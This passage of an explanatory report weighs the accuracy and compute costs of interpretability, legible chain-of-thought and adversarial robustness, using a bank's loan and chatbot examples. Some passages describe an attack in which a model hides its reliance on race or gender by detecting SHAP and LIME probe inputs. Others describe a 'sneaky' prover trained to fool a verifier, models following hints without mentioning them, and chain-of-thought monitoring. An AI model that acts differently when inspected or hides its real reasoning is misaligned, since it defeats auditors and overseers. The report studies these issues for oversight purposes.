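Comparing fast methods by a single score can also be misleading. Selbæk and Hammer damaged explanations on purpose and checked whether six common or proposed measures scored the originals higher. Faithfulness correlation, which is close to the measure in the GRAIL study, did so 98% of the time, and their own test did so 97% of the time. Two measures that give higher scores to short, concentrated explanations favored the original only about a third of the time, because random noise tends to concentrate credit on a few features. A shortcut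 can therefore score better on these two measures by making explanations less accurate.

### Training a model to have the right attributions

Attribution does affect accuracy when it becomes part of training. Suppose the bank's network relies on which branch an applicant used, and the bank considers this a bad reason to refuse a loan. It can train the network to reduce

prediction error + λ × (attribution of the branch)²,

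where λ sets how much the attribution matters. Gradients are the practical choice of attribution here, since they roughly double the compute for each training step. Shapley values from 500 runs would multiply it by several hundred.

The penalty can't improve the best possible fit to the training records, but it can help or hurt accuracy on new applicants. Suppose one bank branch had many defaults because a local factory closed. A network that uses the branch might misclassify 20% of the held-back records, and the penalised network 21%. If the town has recovered by the following year, the error rates on new applicants might be 25% and 22%, so the penalty raises the error rate by one point on the held-back records but lowers it by three on new applicants. If the town has not recovered, the penalty makes the bank's predictions less accurate for new applicants too.

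With a table, the bank could get the same result by deleting the branch column. The penalty is more useful for photographs, where a misleading background can't be deleted like a column and a person has to mark it in each image. In both cases the network may rely on a substitute, such as the applicant's postcode in the bank's table.

Explanations can also serve as extra training material. Selbæk and Hammer describe earlier work by Pruthi and colleagues, who trained student models with a teacher's explanations and judged the explanations by how much the students' accuracy improved. Selbæk and Hammer object that the improvement also depends on the student, because a more capable student can learn more from the same explanations.

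A dishonest developer can make a biased model's attributions look acceptable without changing any real decision. Rawal and colleagues tested an attack in which a model uses race or gender to judge real people, but switches to an irrelevant feature when it detects the artificial inputs that SHAP and LIME create. In all but one of the comparisons across ten experiments, SHAP and LIME ranked race or gender first in at most 5% of cases. Rule of Thumb, a method that uses only real records, did so in more than 89% of cases in every experiment. The attack does not reduce the model's accuracy on real people, so testing the model's predictions would not reveal the attack.

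## What does it cost to make a large language model interpretable?

Attributions can show which words in a prompt affected a language model's answer, but not what the model did with them. To find that out, researchers can study the internal activity of a finished model or train a model whose internal activity is easier to read. Studying a finished model doesn't change its predictions, while changing the training can make a model need more compute, become less accurate or both.

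### Reading a finished model

A language model is a stack of layers. After each layer, the model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, apparently because the network represents far more features than the list has numbers and so spreads each feature over many numbers. Researchers call this superposition.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo superposition:

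1. Researchers run the language model on billions of tokens and record its working state after one layer.
2. For each token, the autoencoder calculates a strength for each of, say, 131,072 features. It keeps the few dozen strongest and sets the rest to zero.
3. Each feature has a direction, which is a list of numbers as long as the working state. The autoencoder multiplies each remaining strength by its feature's direction and adds up the results.
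4. Training adjusts the autoencoder until this sum is as close as possible to the original state.

Somebody, usually another language model, then reads the passages where a feature is active and gives it a name such as "legal disclaimers".

Suppose the language model has 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in its working state. One autoencoder has 2 × 4,096 × 131,072 weights, or about 1.07 billion. Training it on 4 billion tokens takes 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and training one for every layer takes 8.2 × 10²⁰. The 32 autoencoders have over four times as many weights as the language model. Storing the recorded states from all 32 layers at two bytes per number takes about a petabyte. But training the autoencoders takes only a little over 1% of the compute needed to train such a model on 1.35 trillion tokens.

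Large projects have used far more. In 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. The project used more than 6 × 10²² FLOPs, over 20% of GPT-3's training compute, and over 20 petabytes of storage. DeepMind trained autoencoders of several sizes and covered several points in each layer. The successor, Gemma Scope 2, used about 110 petabytes of storage in 2025. Other researchers can use both collections for free, so the compute per user may be small.

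The autoencoder's second drawback is that it loses some of the information in the model's working state. Researchers measure this loss by replacing the working state with the autoencoder's reconstruction and checking how much worse the model's predictions get. In 2024, OpenAI tried this on GPT-4 with an autoencoder that had 16 million features, and GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

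Loss changes slowly with compute. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which the loss of ordinary language models was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.06. At that rate, training with a tenth of the compute raises the loss by about 15%, and a 1% rise in loss is equivalent to losing 15% of the compute. Users of GPT-4 are not affected by the higher loss, because the model they use keeps its own working state.

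Even an autoencoder with better reconstruction could find features that the model does not use. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) cites two results that raise this concern. Heap and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, and the features scored almost as well on automatic tests of interpretability as features from trained models. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found that autoencoders with random components matched fully trained ones on several standard tests.

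### Forcing most weights to zero

This problem does not arise if the parts of the model that people read also produce its output. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) calls a method intrinsic if changing an interpretable part directly changes the model's output. It notes that such models used to be too limited for complex language tasks.

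In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers built a small, interpretable language model by forcing most of its weights to zero during training. Only a few weights feed into each unit, compared with thousands in an ordinary model, so a person can trace the circuit behind a particular behaviour, such as closing a quotation mark in computer code.

The OpenAI team estimated that training such a model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as training an ordinary one. Much of the difference comes from hardware, because standard chips work best on full tables of numbers and usually process the zeros too. If 99% of a layer's million weights are zero, only 10,000 multiplications affect the result, but the chip usually carries out all million. A layer this sparse would need 100 million weights in total to have a million nonzero ones, and so would take about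 100 times the compute of an ordinary layer with a million weights.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested how many of the remaining weights can be understood individually. They removed one weight at a time, ran the model on a body of text and recorded where its predictions changed most. A language model then proposed 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*".

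Suppose removing a weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only where the rule applies reduces that increase to 0.0001, the rule recovers 90% of the effect. A rule passes if it recovers at least 75%, if restoring the weight everywhere else recovers at most 25%, and if the rule applies to no more than half of all tokens. The researchers then checked each weight's best rule on ten new samples of text.

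| Model | Non-zero weights with a passing rule on the original text | Non-zero weights whose rule held up on new text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model of Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model of simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model of general text | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models offer the fairest comparison because they have the same design and training text. Between them, sparsity raised the share of interpretable weights about sixfold. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for sparse models, which matches neither column.) About a quarter of the weights with the largest effect on the loss passed in the sparse models.

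The rules can be specific. One unit in the OpenAI model responds to numbers and has nine working input weights. The test found separate rules for these weights, including rules for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

Still, 85% of the working weights in the OpenAI model have no reliable rule. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim count the zero weights as explained when they conclude that most parameters in the sparse models have an explanation. Their test probably misses some interpretable weights, because its rules can refer only to nearby tokens and can't express ideas like "this phrase refers to a person". But a rule that passes the test describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

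### A fixed dictionary inside the model

Mack and colleagues restrict the model's activity instead of its weights. Each layer of a language model consists mainly of attention, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Their ParityTransformer has a sparse bottleneck in front of every feed-forward block. The bottleneck works much like a sparse autoencoder, except that the feed-forward block receives only the reconstruction, so a feature that is switched off can't affect the block.

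A bottleneck like this is usually slow because the chip has to fetch a huge table of feature directions from memory at every layer. The ParityTransformer needs no table because it calculates each direction from the feature's number. For example, feature 13 is 1101 in binary. Each entry in its direction uses a fixed selection of these digits, and is positive if the selection contains an even number of ones and negative if the number is odd. An entry that uses the first two digits (1 and 1) is positive, and one that uses the first and third (1 and 0) is negative.

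With well-chosen selections, any two directions are almost at right angles, so the features interfere little with each other. In the larger model, two directions overlap by at most about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. To find active features, the model scores a first group, keeps the strongest, and then scores only the features linked to those.

With these shortcuts, the 1.3-billion-parameter ParityTransformer takes 1.22 times as long per training token as an ordinary model, compared with 3.15 times for a bottleneck that learns its table of directions. But the ParityTransformer needs far more tokens to reach about the same loss.

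| Model size | Tokens for the ordinary model | Tokens for the ParityTransformer | Ratio of tokens | Ratio of time per token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 205 million parameters | 2.13 billion | 20 billion | 9.4 | 1.47 | 13.8 |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 3.0 billion | 20 billion | 6.7 | 1.22 | 8.1 |

At the measured speeds, the larger ParityTransformer takes about 27 hours to train on four Nvidia H200 chips, and the ordinary model takes just over three. Mack and colleagues report that training takes 8 to 14 times as long at 1.3 billion parameters, but the 14 fits their smaller model. A version of the smaller model with a third stage of features takes about 19 times as long to train as an ordinary one.

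The fall from 13.8 to 8.1 is encouraging, but two model sizes are not enough to establish a trend. The true cost may also be higher, because the ordinary models were not trained efficiently. The larger one was trained on 2.3 tokens per parameter, well below the usual guideline of 20. The same compute could have trained a model with about 440 million parameters on 8.8 billion tokens, which would probably have reached a lower loss.

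To find out what the extra compute improves, Mack and colleagues compared the ParityTransformer's features with those of sparse autoencoders trained on the ordinary models. They edited features to change the model's answer in three well-studied tasks, such as choosing the right pronoun, and the ParityTransformer needed fewer edits in all three. Its features were also slightly better for detecting whether a concept was present, scoring 0.80 against the autoencoders' 0.77 to 0.79. But they were harder to describe in words, scoring 0.80 against 0.86 to 0.89.

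The bottleneck also leaves attention unrestricted. Putting one in front of attention as well gave a similar loss but less interpretable features. For most developers, somewhat better control over half of each layer probably isn't worth eight times the training compute.

### Naming the concepts in advance

The ParityTransformer's features have no names until somebody studies them. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, chose names for the features of their model, Steerling-8B, before training it. The model has about 8 billion parameters and applies the concept bottleneck, which researchers first used on images, to text.

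They first needed a list of concepts:

1. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages, and a language model tagged each passage with its topics, purpose and tone.
2. They grouped the 14 million different tags by meaning, discarded incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates. This left 33,732 concepts, including a small number of fixed labels for tone and similar properties.
3. They trained a smaller model to recognise these concepts and ran it on all 1.5 trillion tokens of their text collection.

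Steerling-8B has a concept module between the main network and the final step, which scores every possible next token. The module splits the network's working state into three parts: a weighted sum of directions for the named concepts, a similar sum for 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model learns by itself, and a residual, which is whatever is left. Because the final step is linear, each token's score is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions.

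Suppose the model gives the word "goal" a score of 5.0, and the direction for the concept "football" adds 3.0 to that score at full strength. At a strength of 0.9, "football" contributes 2.7. Other named concepts contribute 0.6, unnamed concepts 1.1 and the residual 0.6, which brings the total to 5.0. An operator can also strengthen or suppress "football" and see how the text changes.

The module makes up about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. In the smallest test model, where the rest of the network has 9 million parameters, it makes up 89%. This share falls with scale because the list of concepts stays the same length, so the module grows in proportion to the width of the network, while the rest grows with the square of the width and with the number of layers. In the largest language models, the module would make up less than 1% of the parameters.

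This 4% doesn't include any accuracy the model might lose at predicting text. But the residual lets the module pass on everything, because the three parts always add up to the original working state. The final step can therefore receive the same numbers as it would without a module. Training pushes the model to use concepts by rewarding it for recognising them and sometimes switching the residual off.

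At about 1.5 billion parameters, removing the residual entirely lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday common sense, from about 36% to 31%. Madsen and colleagues therefore kept it. Gao and colleagues describe designs that keep a residual as giving up some fidelity for capability, as the side channels in image models do.

After 1.35 trillion tokens of training, concepts made up about 88% of the total size of the contributions to Steerling-8B's token scores, and the residual made up the other 12%. But the 88% includes unnamed concepts, so it doesn't measure how much of a prediction a person can understand.

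### Does the penalty grow with scale?

Madsen and colleagues tested whether the concept module hurts performance more as models grow. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens and can choose the order in which it fills them within blocks of 64. They therefore tested both diffusion models and ordinary next-token models, with and without the module. For each of four compute budgets, they trained models of four to six sizes and estimated the lowest loss achievable with that budget. They then fitted curves to the results.

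| Type of model | Loss is proportional to compute to the power | Estimated loss with unlimited compute (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Next-token with concepts | −0.070 | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

They conclude that the module adds a small, fixed penalty rather than one that grows with scale. Taken literally, the results imply that models with concepts would eventually pull ahead, because ten times the compute lowers their loss by about 15%, compared with about 13% for ordinary next-token models.

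Madsen and colleagues themselves doubt that the steeper trend is real. The list of 33,732 concepts takes up most of the smallest concept models, so these models do badly for their size. Larger models don't have this handicap, which makes improvement with scale look faster than it is. Without the handicap, the concept models' trend could be steeper than the ordinary models', the same or flatter. The penalty would grow with scale only if the trend were flatter.

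The word "offset" is also misleading because it refers to the exponents, and a fixed difference between exponents produces a growing difference in loss. With a difference of 0.01, the ratio between the two losses changes by about 7% for every thousandfold increase in compute. The penalty would stay fixed only if the exponents were the same.

The estimates for unlimited compute are another reason for caution. They should mostly reflect how unpredictable the text is, which a concept module can't change, yet they are much lower for the models with concepts. The intervals are also very wide, particularly for diffusion models with concepts. The curves probably can't separate the small models' disadvantage from the long-run trend.

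The most direct evidence comes from comparing models with and without the concept module, but their training budgets overlap only between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOPs. Training Steerling-8B took 7.6 × 10²² FLOPs, 760 times the largest budget for models without the module.

A curve fitted to the small concept models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. This is a good prediction for such a long extrapolation, although closing the gap would take about twice the compute at the rate the plain diffusion models improved. The result shows only that concept models follow their own trend, not how they compare with ordinary models of that size. The experiments make a very large penalty unlikely, but training an 8-billion-parameter model without the module on the same text would be a much better test.

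The evidence that larger models also become easier to understand is mixed. In the small models, all four of the team's interpretability measures improved with compute, including how well the words most associated with each concept matched its name. During Steerling-8B's main training run, however, this match peaked in the first third and then declined slightly. The named and unnamed concepts also began to overlap more towards the end. The team attributes this overlap to its training schedule and partly corrected it later.

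### Benchmarks and labels

Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times the compute. It averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 57.8% for six other models. After it was trained to follow instructions, it was further behind, averaging 33.6% on six benchmarks, 26% below the 45.4% average for five other models.

Two of the older models, Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, are more useful comparisons because their compute was closer to Steerling-8B's. Each was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule took only about 1.3 times as much compute. Before instruction training, they averaged 48.2% and 49.3%, less than Steerling-8B. But Steerling-8B's lead comes entirely from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, on which it scored 44.4%, Llama 2 7B 13.1% and DeepSeek 7B 17.4%. Without GSM8K, Steerling-8B averaged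 52.9%, Llama 2 7B 54.0% and DeepSeek 7B 54.6%. Guide Labs had added a lot of maths to the last 150 billion tokens of Steerling-8B's training.

These scores don't isolate the effect of interpretability. The team hid too many tokens late in the main run, and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak before later training repaired the damage. Some of Steerling-8B's shortfall is therefore due to mistakes unrelated to concepts. On the other hand, training data has improved since Llama 2 appeared in 2023, so matching Llama 2 with similar compute in 2026 doesn't prove that the concept module has no effect on the scores.

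Labelling the text also takes compute. The model that recognises concepts has about 0.6 billion parameters, so running it on 1.5 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOPs. The first round of tagging used a 24-billion-parameter model. If each of the 44 million passages required 500 tokens of reading and writing, this step would add about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs. Together, the two steps come to roughly 4% of Steerling-8B's training compute, about as much as the concept module adds. Guide Labs can reuse the labels for other models, but a developer using different text would have to label it.

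Labels can also be wrong or too vague. The team showed people the words most typical of a concept, without its name, and asked whether the words formed a recognisable idea; 55% of the responses were yes. In a second test, on 34 concepts, people rated how well names fitted the words. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. The automatic names are therefore about as good as one could expect, but a sizeable minority of the concepts may not be very clear.

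Strengthening a concept inside Steerling-8B worked no better overall than asking for it in the prompt. In a test before the later training, strengthening made the concept appear more clearly in the text than prompting did, but it made the writing worse. On a combined score out of 2, strengthening got 1.02 and prompting got 1.16. The later training raised the score for strengthening to 1.15.

### What each approach lets people see

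| Approach | Extra training compute | What people can read | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | About 1% in the example above, much more in large projects | Features that are active after a given layer | What the reconstruction misses, and whether the model uses a feature |
| Weight-sparse transformer | 100 to 1,000 times the total | Which units affect which others | The role of most working weights |
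| ParityTransformer | About 8 times the total at 1.3 billion parameters | Every feature that enters a feed-forward block | How attention works, and the meaning of features that are hard to describe |
| Steerling-8B | About 4% for the module and 4% for labels, plus an unknown effect on loss | How much each named concept contributed to a token's score | How the network chose the concepts, and what the unnamed concepts and residual represent |

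Suppose a bank's chatbot tells a customer that their loan application looks weak, and the bank wants to know whether the customer's nationality affected the answer. Steerling-8B could show that the concept "financial risk" contributed most to the word "weak". But if nationality had affected how strongly the network activated "financial risk", the breakdown by concept would not show it, because that influence occurs before the concept module.

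A sparse autoencoder on an earlier layer might find a feature for nationality. The bank could then switch the feature off and see whether the answer changed. If it did, that would be good evidence that nationality mattered. If it didn't, the model might still have used nationality in a way the autoencoder missed.

A weight-sparse model could in principle let the bank follow the whole path from the customer's nationality to the answer. But the existing ones are far too small to give advice about loans, and training one as capable as an ordinary chatbot would cost at least 100 times the chatbot's already huge training bill. The ParityTransformer would let the bank switch off a feature at every feed-forward block, but the largest one so far has only 1.3 billion parameters and has had little training. To use one of the most capable models, the bank will probably have to rely on an autoencoder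 or another post hoc method. It can train an autoencoder only if the developer gives it access to the model's internal activity.

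## Does readable reasoning make a language model less accurate or more expensive?

The bank could also read the reasoning that its chatbot writes before it answers. Writing out this reasoning, called a chain of thought, makes language models more accurate, so most leading models already do it. The bank would not need a specially designed model, like those with readable internals in the previous section. But developers train models mainly to reach right answers, and keeping the reasoning clear enough to check can lower accuracy or make each answer longer.

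### A game between a prover and a verifier

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, measured how much accuracy a model loses on school maths problems when its solutions must be legible, meaning clear and easy to check. They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family solely to get correct answers. It solved many more problems, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible.

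The team then trained the same starting model, the prover, to write solutions that a much weaker model, the verifier, could check. The verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute.

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover learns to write solutions that the verifier accepts. In its "helpful" role, it gets a reward for convincing solutions that are right. In its "sneaky" role, it gets a reward for convincing solutions that are wrong.
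3. The new solutions join the verifier's training data, both models return to their starting weights, and the next round begins.

The verifier gets harder to fool each round, so the helpful prover has to write out steps that would be hard to fake in a wrong solution.

Kirchner and colleagues also gave 75 people 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that people made nearly twice as many errors when the model had been trained only for right answers. Training with the game avoided this increase but raised accuracy only half as much. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 80% for answer-only training and 60% for the game, which implies about 40% for the starting model.

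| Model | Problems solved | Errors by human checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | about 40% | Baseline |
| Trained only for right answers | 80% | Nearly double |
| Trained to be checkable | 60% | About the same as baseline |

Kirchner and colleagues call the shortfall in accuracy a "legibility tax", citing a 2022 essay on "alignment taxes" by their co-author Jan Leike.

In this experiment, the checkable model's lower accuracy roughly cancels the benefit of easier checking. Suppose people misjudge 10% of the checkable model's solutions and 20% of the more accurate model's, whether the solutions are right or wrong. Out of 1,000 problems, the checkable model gets 400 wrong, and people approve 40 of those. The more accurate model gets only 200 wrong, and people also approve 40 of those, but they approve 640 of its correct solutions, compared with 540 from the checkable model. The actual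 results may favour the checkable model more than this example does, because people's judgement worsened most on problems that the accurate model could not reliably solve.

The 20 points may also overstate how much accuracy is lost by training for readability. The prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, possibly because the helpful and sneaky roles shared the same weights. The model trained only for right answers had only one role. The results also depended on the verifier's size. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover became accurate but hard to read. With one 10,000 times smaller, training became unstable and the prover was weak.

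### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem and another write the explanation, and Kim and Lee tried this. They trained a solver only to get right answers, then froze it. A translator rewrote the solver's work for a small verifier and was penalized for changing the final answer. As in the original game, a sneaky version of the translator produced convincing wrong solutions for the verifier to learn from. Kim and Lee proved that at a perfect equilibrium, the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier accepts the translator's solution only when that answer is right.

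The method was tested on 1,024 school maths problems, with Llama 2 7B as the solver and translator and a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the verifier.

| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B before this training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained with a version of the original game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. This is close to guaranteed once a translator learns to copy the answer. Kim and Lee did not test whether people find the translations easier to check. They report only that the text generally became shorter and better structured. They also note that the single model may have done so badly partly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof.

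The remedy avoids the loss of accuracy but uses more compute. Suppose a problem takes 100 tokens, the solution 300 and the translation 200. The solver processes 400 tokens. A translator of the same size then reads those 400 and writes 200 more, which brings the total to 1,000 tokens, or 2.5 times what the solver processes alone. However, the translator only has to run when somebody wants to check an answer. If that happens for one answer in 100, the average number of tokens per answer rises by only 1.5%. The developer also has to train the translator and verifier over several rounds.

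A translation may not describe how the solver found the answer. Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if it has the same final answer, even if the argument differs. For example, the solver might try numbers until one fits, and the translator might then present an algebraic solution. For a maths problem this hardly matters, since a valid proof supports the answer however the solver reached it. Kirchner and colleagues likewise distinguish legibility, which lets people check whether a solution is right, from explainability, which concerns how the model reached it.

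The difference matters much more for a loan. No proof can establish that somebody will default, and a rejected applicant wants to know what the decision was based on. If the solver had relied on nationality, a translator could keep the same verdict and justify it with a sensible paragraph about debt. The translation is then a post hoc explanation and, like the others, may not reflect how the decision was made.

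Banks may face this problem even without their own translator. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning models give users summaries of their reasoning instead of the original text.

### Longer reasoning from a smaller model

Another way to get readable reasoning is to use a smaller model and let it reason at greater length. In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), OpenAI studied how well one model, the monitor, could predict facts about another model's behaviour, such as whether that model had relied on a hint. Monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and answers, and longer reasoning generally improved their predictions.

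OpenAI trained models with up to a 100-fold difference in pretraining compute and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was usually easier to monitor. One likely reason is that a larger model does more computation for each token it writes, so less of its work has to appear in the text.

OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for both the extra inference compute and the performance that a company gives up by spending this compute on a smaller model instead of letting the larger one reason for longer. OpenAI describes the performance loss as small, but gives no single figure for either the loss or the extra compute.

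The extra compute depends on how much more the smaller model has to write. By the usual rule of thumb, a 70-billion-parameter model uses 7 × 10¹³ FLOPs to write 500 tokens, which is enough for a 7-billion-parameter model to write 5,000. If the smaller model needs 10,000 tokens to match the larger one, the compute doubles. If it needs only 3,000, the bank saves compute and there is no tax in this sense, though its customers may wait longer. OpenAI's comparison leaves out waiting time and uses only one training run per model, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

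An option that uses less compute is to ask the model a follow-up question, such as whether it used a hint, and monitor the reasoning it writes in response. OpenAI found in preliminary tests that this generally helped, especially when the original reasoning was short. The follow-up requires extra compute only for the answers somebody wants to examine.

OpenAI also found that two of its large reinforcement learning runs did not materially reduce monitorability, although reinforcement learning made the solutions in Kirchner and colleagues' study unreadable. The results are compatible because the tests differ. A monitor may be able to predict a model's behaviour from text that a person can't check in 45 seconds.

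### How much text a reader needs

Later studies give a better idea of how many tokens readable reasoning takes. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, to reason more briefly. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the average length of its reasoning fell from 71 sentences to 24. Another language model rated how complete and understandable the reasoning was on a scale from 0 to 4, and the average rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48.

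The researchers then trained the shortened model to write reasoning that carried more information about its answer. This recovered 56% of the lost score and kept 80% of the token savings. On competition maths, it recovered only 24% and kept 73%.

A model can drop two-thirds of its text while its average rating falls by only 8% of the scale. I would be cautious about calling the dropped text padding, because a few answers could be missing a crucial step without lowering the average much.

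A weaker reader may need more of the text. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models on maths, science and logic questions. They gave the opening part of each to much weaker models and checked whether those models could reach the right answer. Reasoning from more accurate models tended to help less (the correlation between accuracy and helpfulness was −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, at 81%, but ranked 11th of the 12 for helpfulness.

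That correlation is modest, and Kimi K2 Thinking ranked first for helpfulness with one of the highest accuracies, 70%. Helpfulness rankings follow length more closely than they follow accuracy, and the six models that wrote the most took the top six places. The ranking stayed fairly similar after Roytburg and colleagues adjusted for length, so length doesn't fully explain it. But average lengths ranged from 686 to 5,716 tokens, and for two models of the same size, that difference would mean about eight times the compute for writing the reasoning.

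### Readable steps may not be the ones that matter

A person can follow every step of a model's reasoning even when that reasoning had little influence on the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) therefore measured each step's influence in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* by cutting the reasoning off after the step and having the model finish it 50 times. They counted a step as consequential if it changed the chance of reaching the original final answer by more than 10 percentage points.

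In one geometry problem, two steps suggested in almost the same words that there might be an error. The first had no effect, but the second led the model to find a sign error and raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

Consequential steps were rare, making up 1.8% of the steps in one set of answers from a small model. Other language models were bad at finding them from the text. The best model without special training scored one-ninth of the maximum that sampling noise allowed. Models trained for the task reached about half of that maximum when the final answer was wrong, but only 10–20% when it was right.

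Some reasoning had no consequential steps. Du and colleagues asked a small model to judge 100 everyday moral disputes, and 58% of its responses contained at least one consequential step. When the prompt included a hint about the answer, only 15% did, and the model agreed with the hint 95% of the time. In most of the cases with a hint, the answer was probably determined before the reasoning began. Du and colleagues also cite earlier tests in which models often followed a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning.

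The other 98% of steps may still be useful. If a model works out the same intermediate result every time it restarts, writing that result down won't change how likely it is to reach the final answer, even if the answer depends on that result. Du and colleagues also tested models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, which are far smaller than the leading ones.

Checking which reasoning steps matter takes far more compute than writing them. A response with 100 steps needs 5,000 continuations, each about half as long as the response on average, so the test generates about 2,500 times as many tokens as the response itself. Many feature attributions need a number of reruns in the same range.

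Written reasoning is probably a better guide to how a model reached its answer when the problem is hard. In the same study, answers to difficult competition problems almost always had at least one consequential step, while answers to easy ones often had none. Du and colleagues also cite evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer. Paying for readable reasoning would therefore be more worthwhile for a bank on a complicated business loan than on a routine application, which the model may be able to decide without written reasoning.

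## Why does making a model robust cost accuracy and compute?

A model that people can understand may still be easy to fool. Suppose the bank uses a neural network to check photographs of identity cards. A forger might get a fake accepted by making changes to the photograph's pixels that are too small for a person to notice. Training the network to resist such changes usually makes it less accurate on ordinary photographs and takes many times more compute than ordinary training.

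### What robustness means

Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. Each photograph is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. In the usual test, an attacker may change every number by up to ε = 8/255, or about 3% of the full range. A classifier f is robust on a photograph x with label y if

f(x + δ) = y for every δ whose entries all lie between −ε and ε,

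where δ is the list of changes. Robust accuracy is the share of test photographs that meet this condition. It can't exceed ordinary accuracy, because the attacker may also change nothing.

Tiny changes to an image matter because their effects add up. Suppose a linear model multiplies each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. Changing one number by 8/255 moves the total by only 0.0003, but changing all of them by that amount in the harmful direction moves it by 0.96. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) attacked an ordinary network, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.8% to zero.

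Nobody can try every possible change, so researchers run programs that search for harmful ones. The standard program, AutoAttack, combines four attacks, and a photograph counts as robust only if all four fail. A better attack might succeed, so the published figures are upper limits.

### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training replaces the ordinary loss with the worst loss that an attacker could cause:

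minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ],

where θ stands for the network's weights and L is the loss. The attacker's problem, the maximum, sits inside the trainer's problem, the minimum. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so training approximates it for each batch of photographs:

1. Add a small random change to each photograph.
2. Use backpropagation to find which direction of change in each number raises the loss.
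3. Move every number by 2/255 in that direction, and trim any total change that exceeds 8/255.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been ten attack steps.
5. Update the weights to reduce the loss on the altered photographs.

An ordinary training step runs the network forward and backward once. Adversarial training with ten attack steps per update does this 11 times, so training takes roughly 11 times as long. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) likewise describes adversarial training as typically more than ten times slower.

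The increase in FLOPs is somewhat smaller. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, point out that an attack step needs gradients only for the pixels, not for the weights, which halves the compute for the backward pass. An attack step then takes as much compute as two predictions, and an ordinary training step as much as three. With 10 attack steps per training step, the total is (10 × 2 + 3) / 3, or about 7.7 times the compute of ordinary training. The bank's small loan network would take 2.2 trillion FLOPs to train instead of 290 billion, which is still only minutes on a laptop.

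A single attack step would reduce the multiple to about 1.7. But *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) notes that single-step training suffers from "catastrophic overfitting", in which the network learns to resist the one-step attack but few others.

### When accuracy and robustness must conflict

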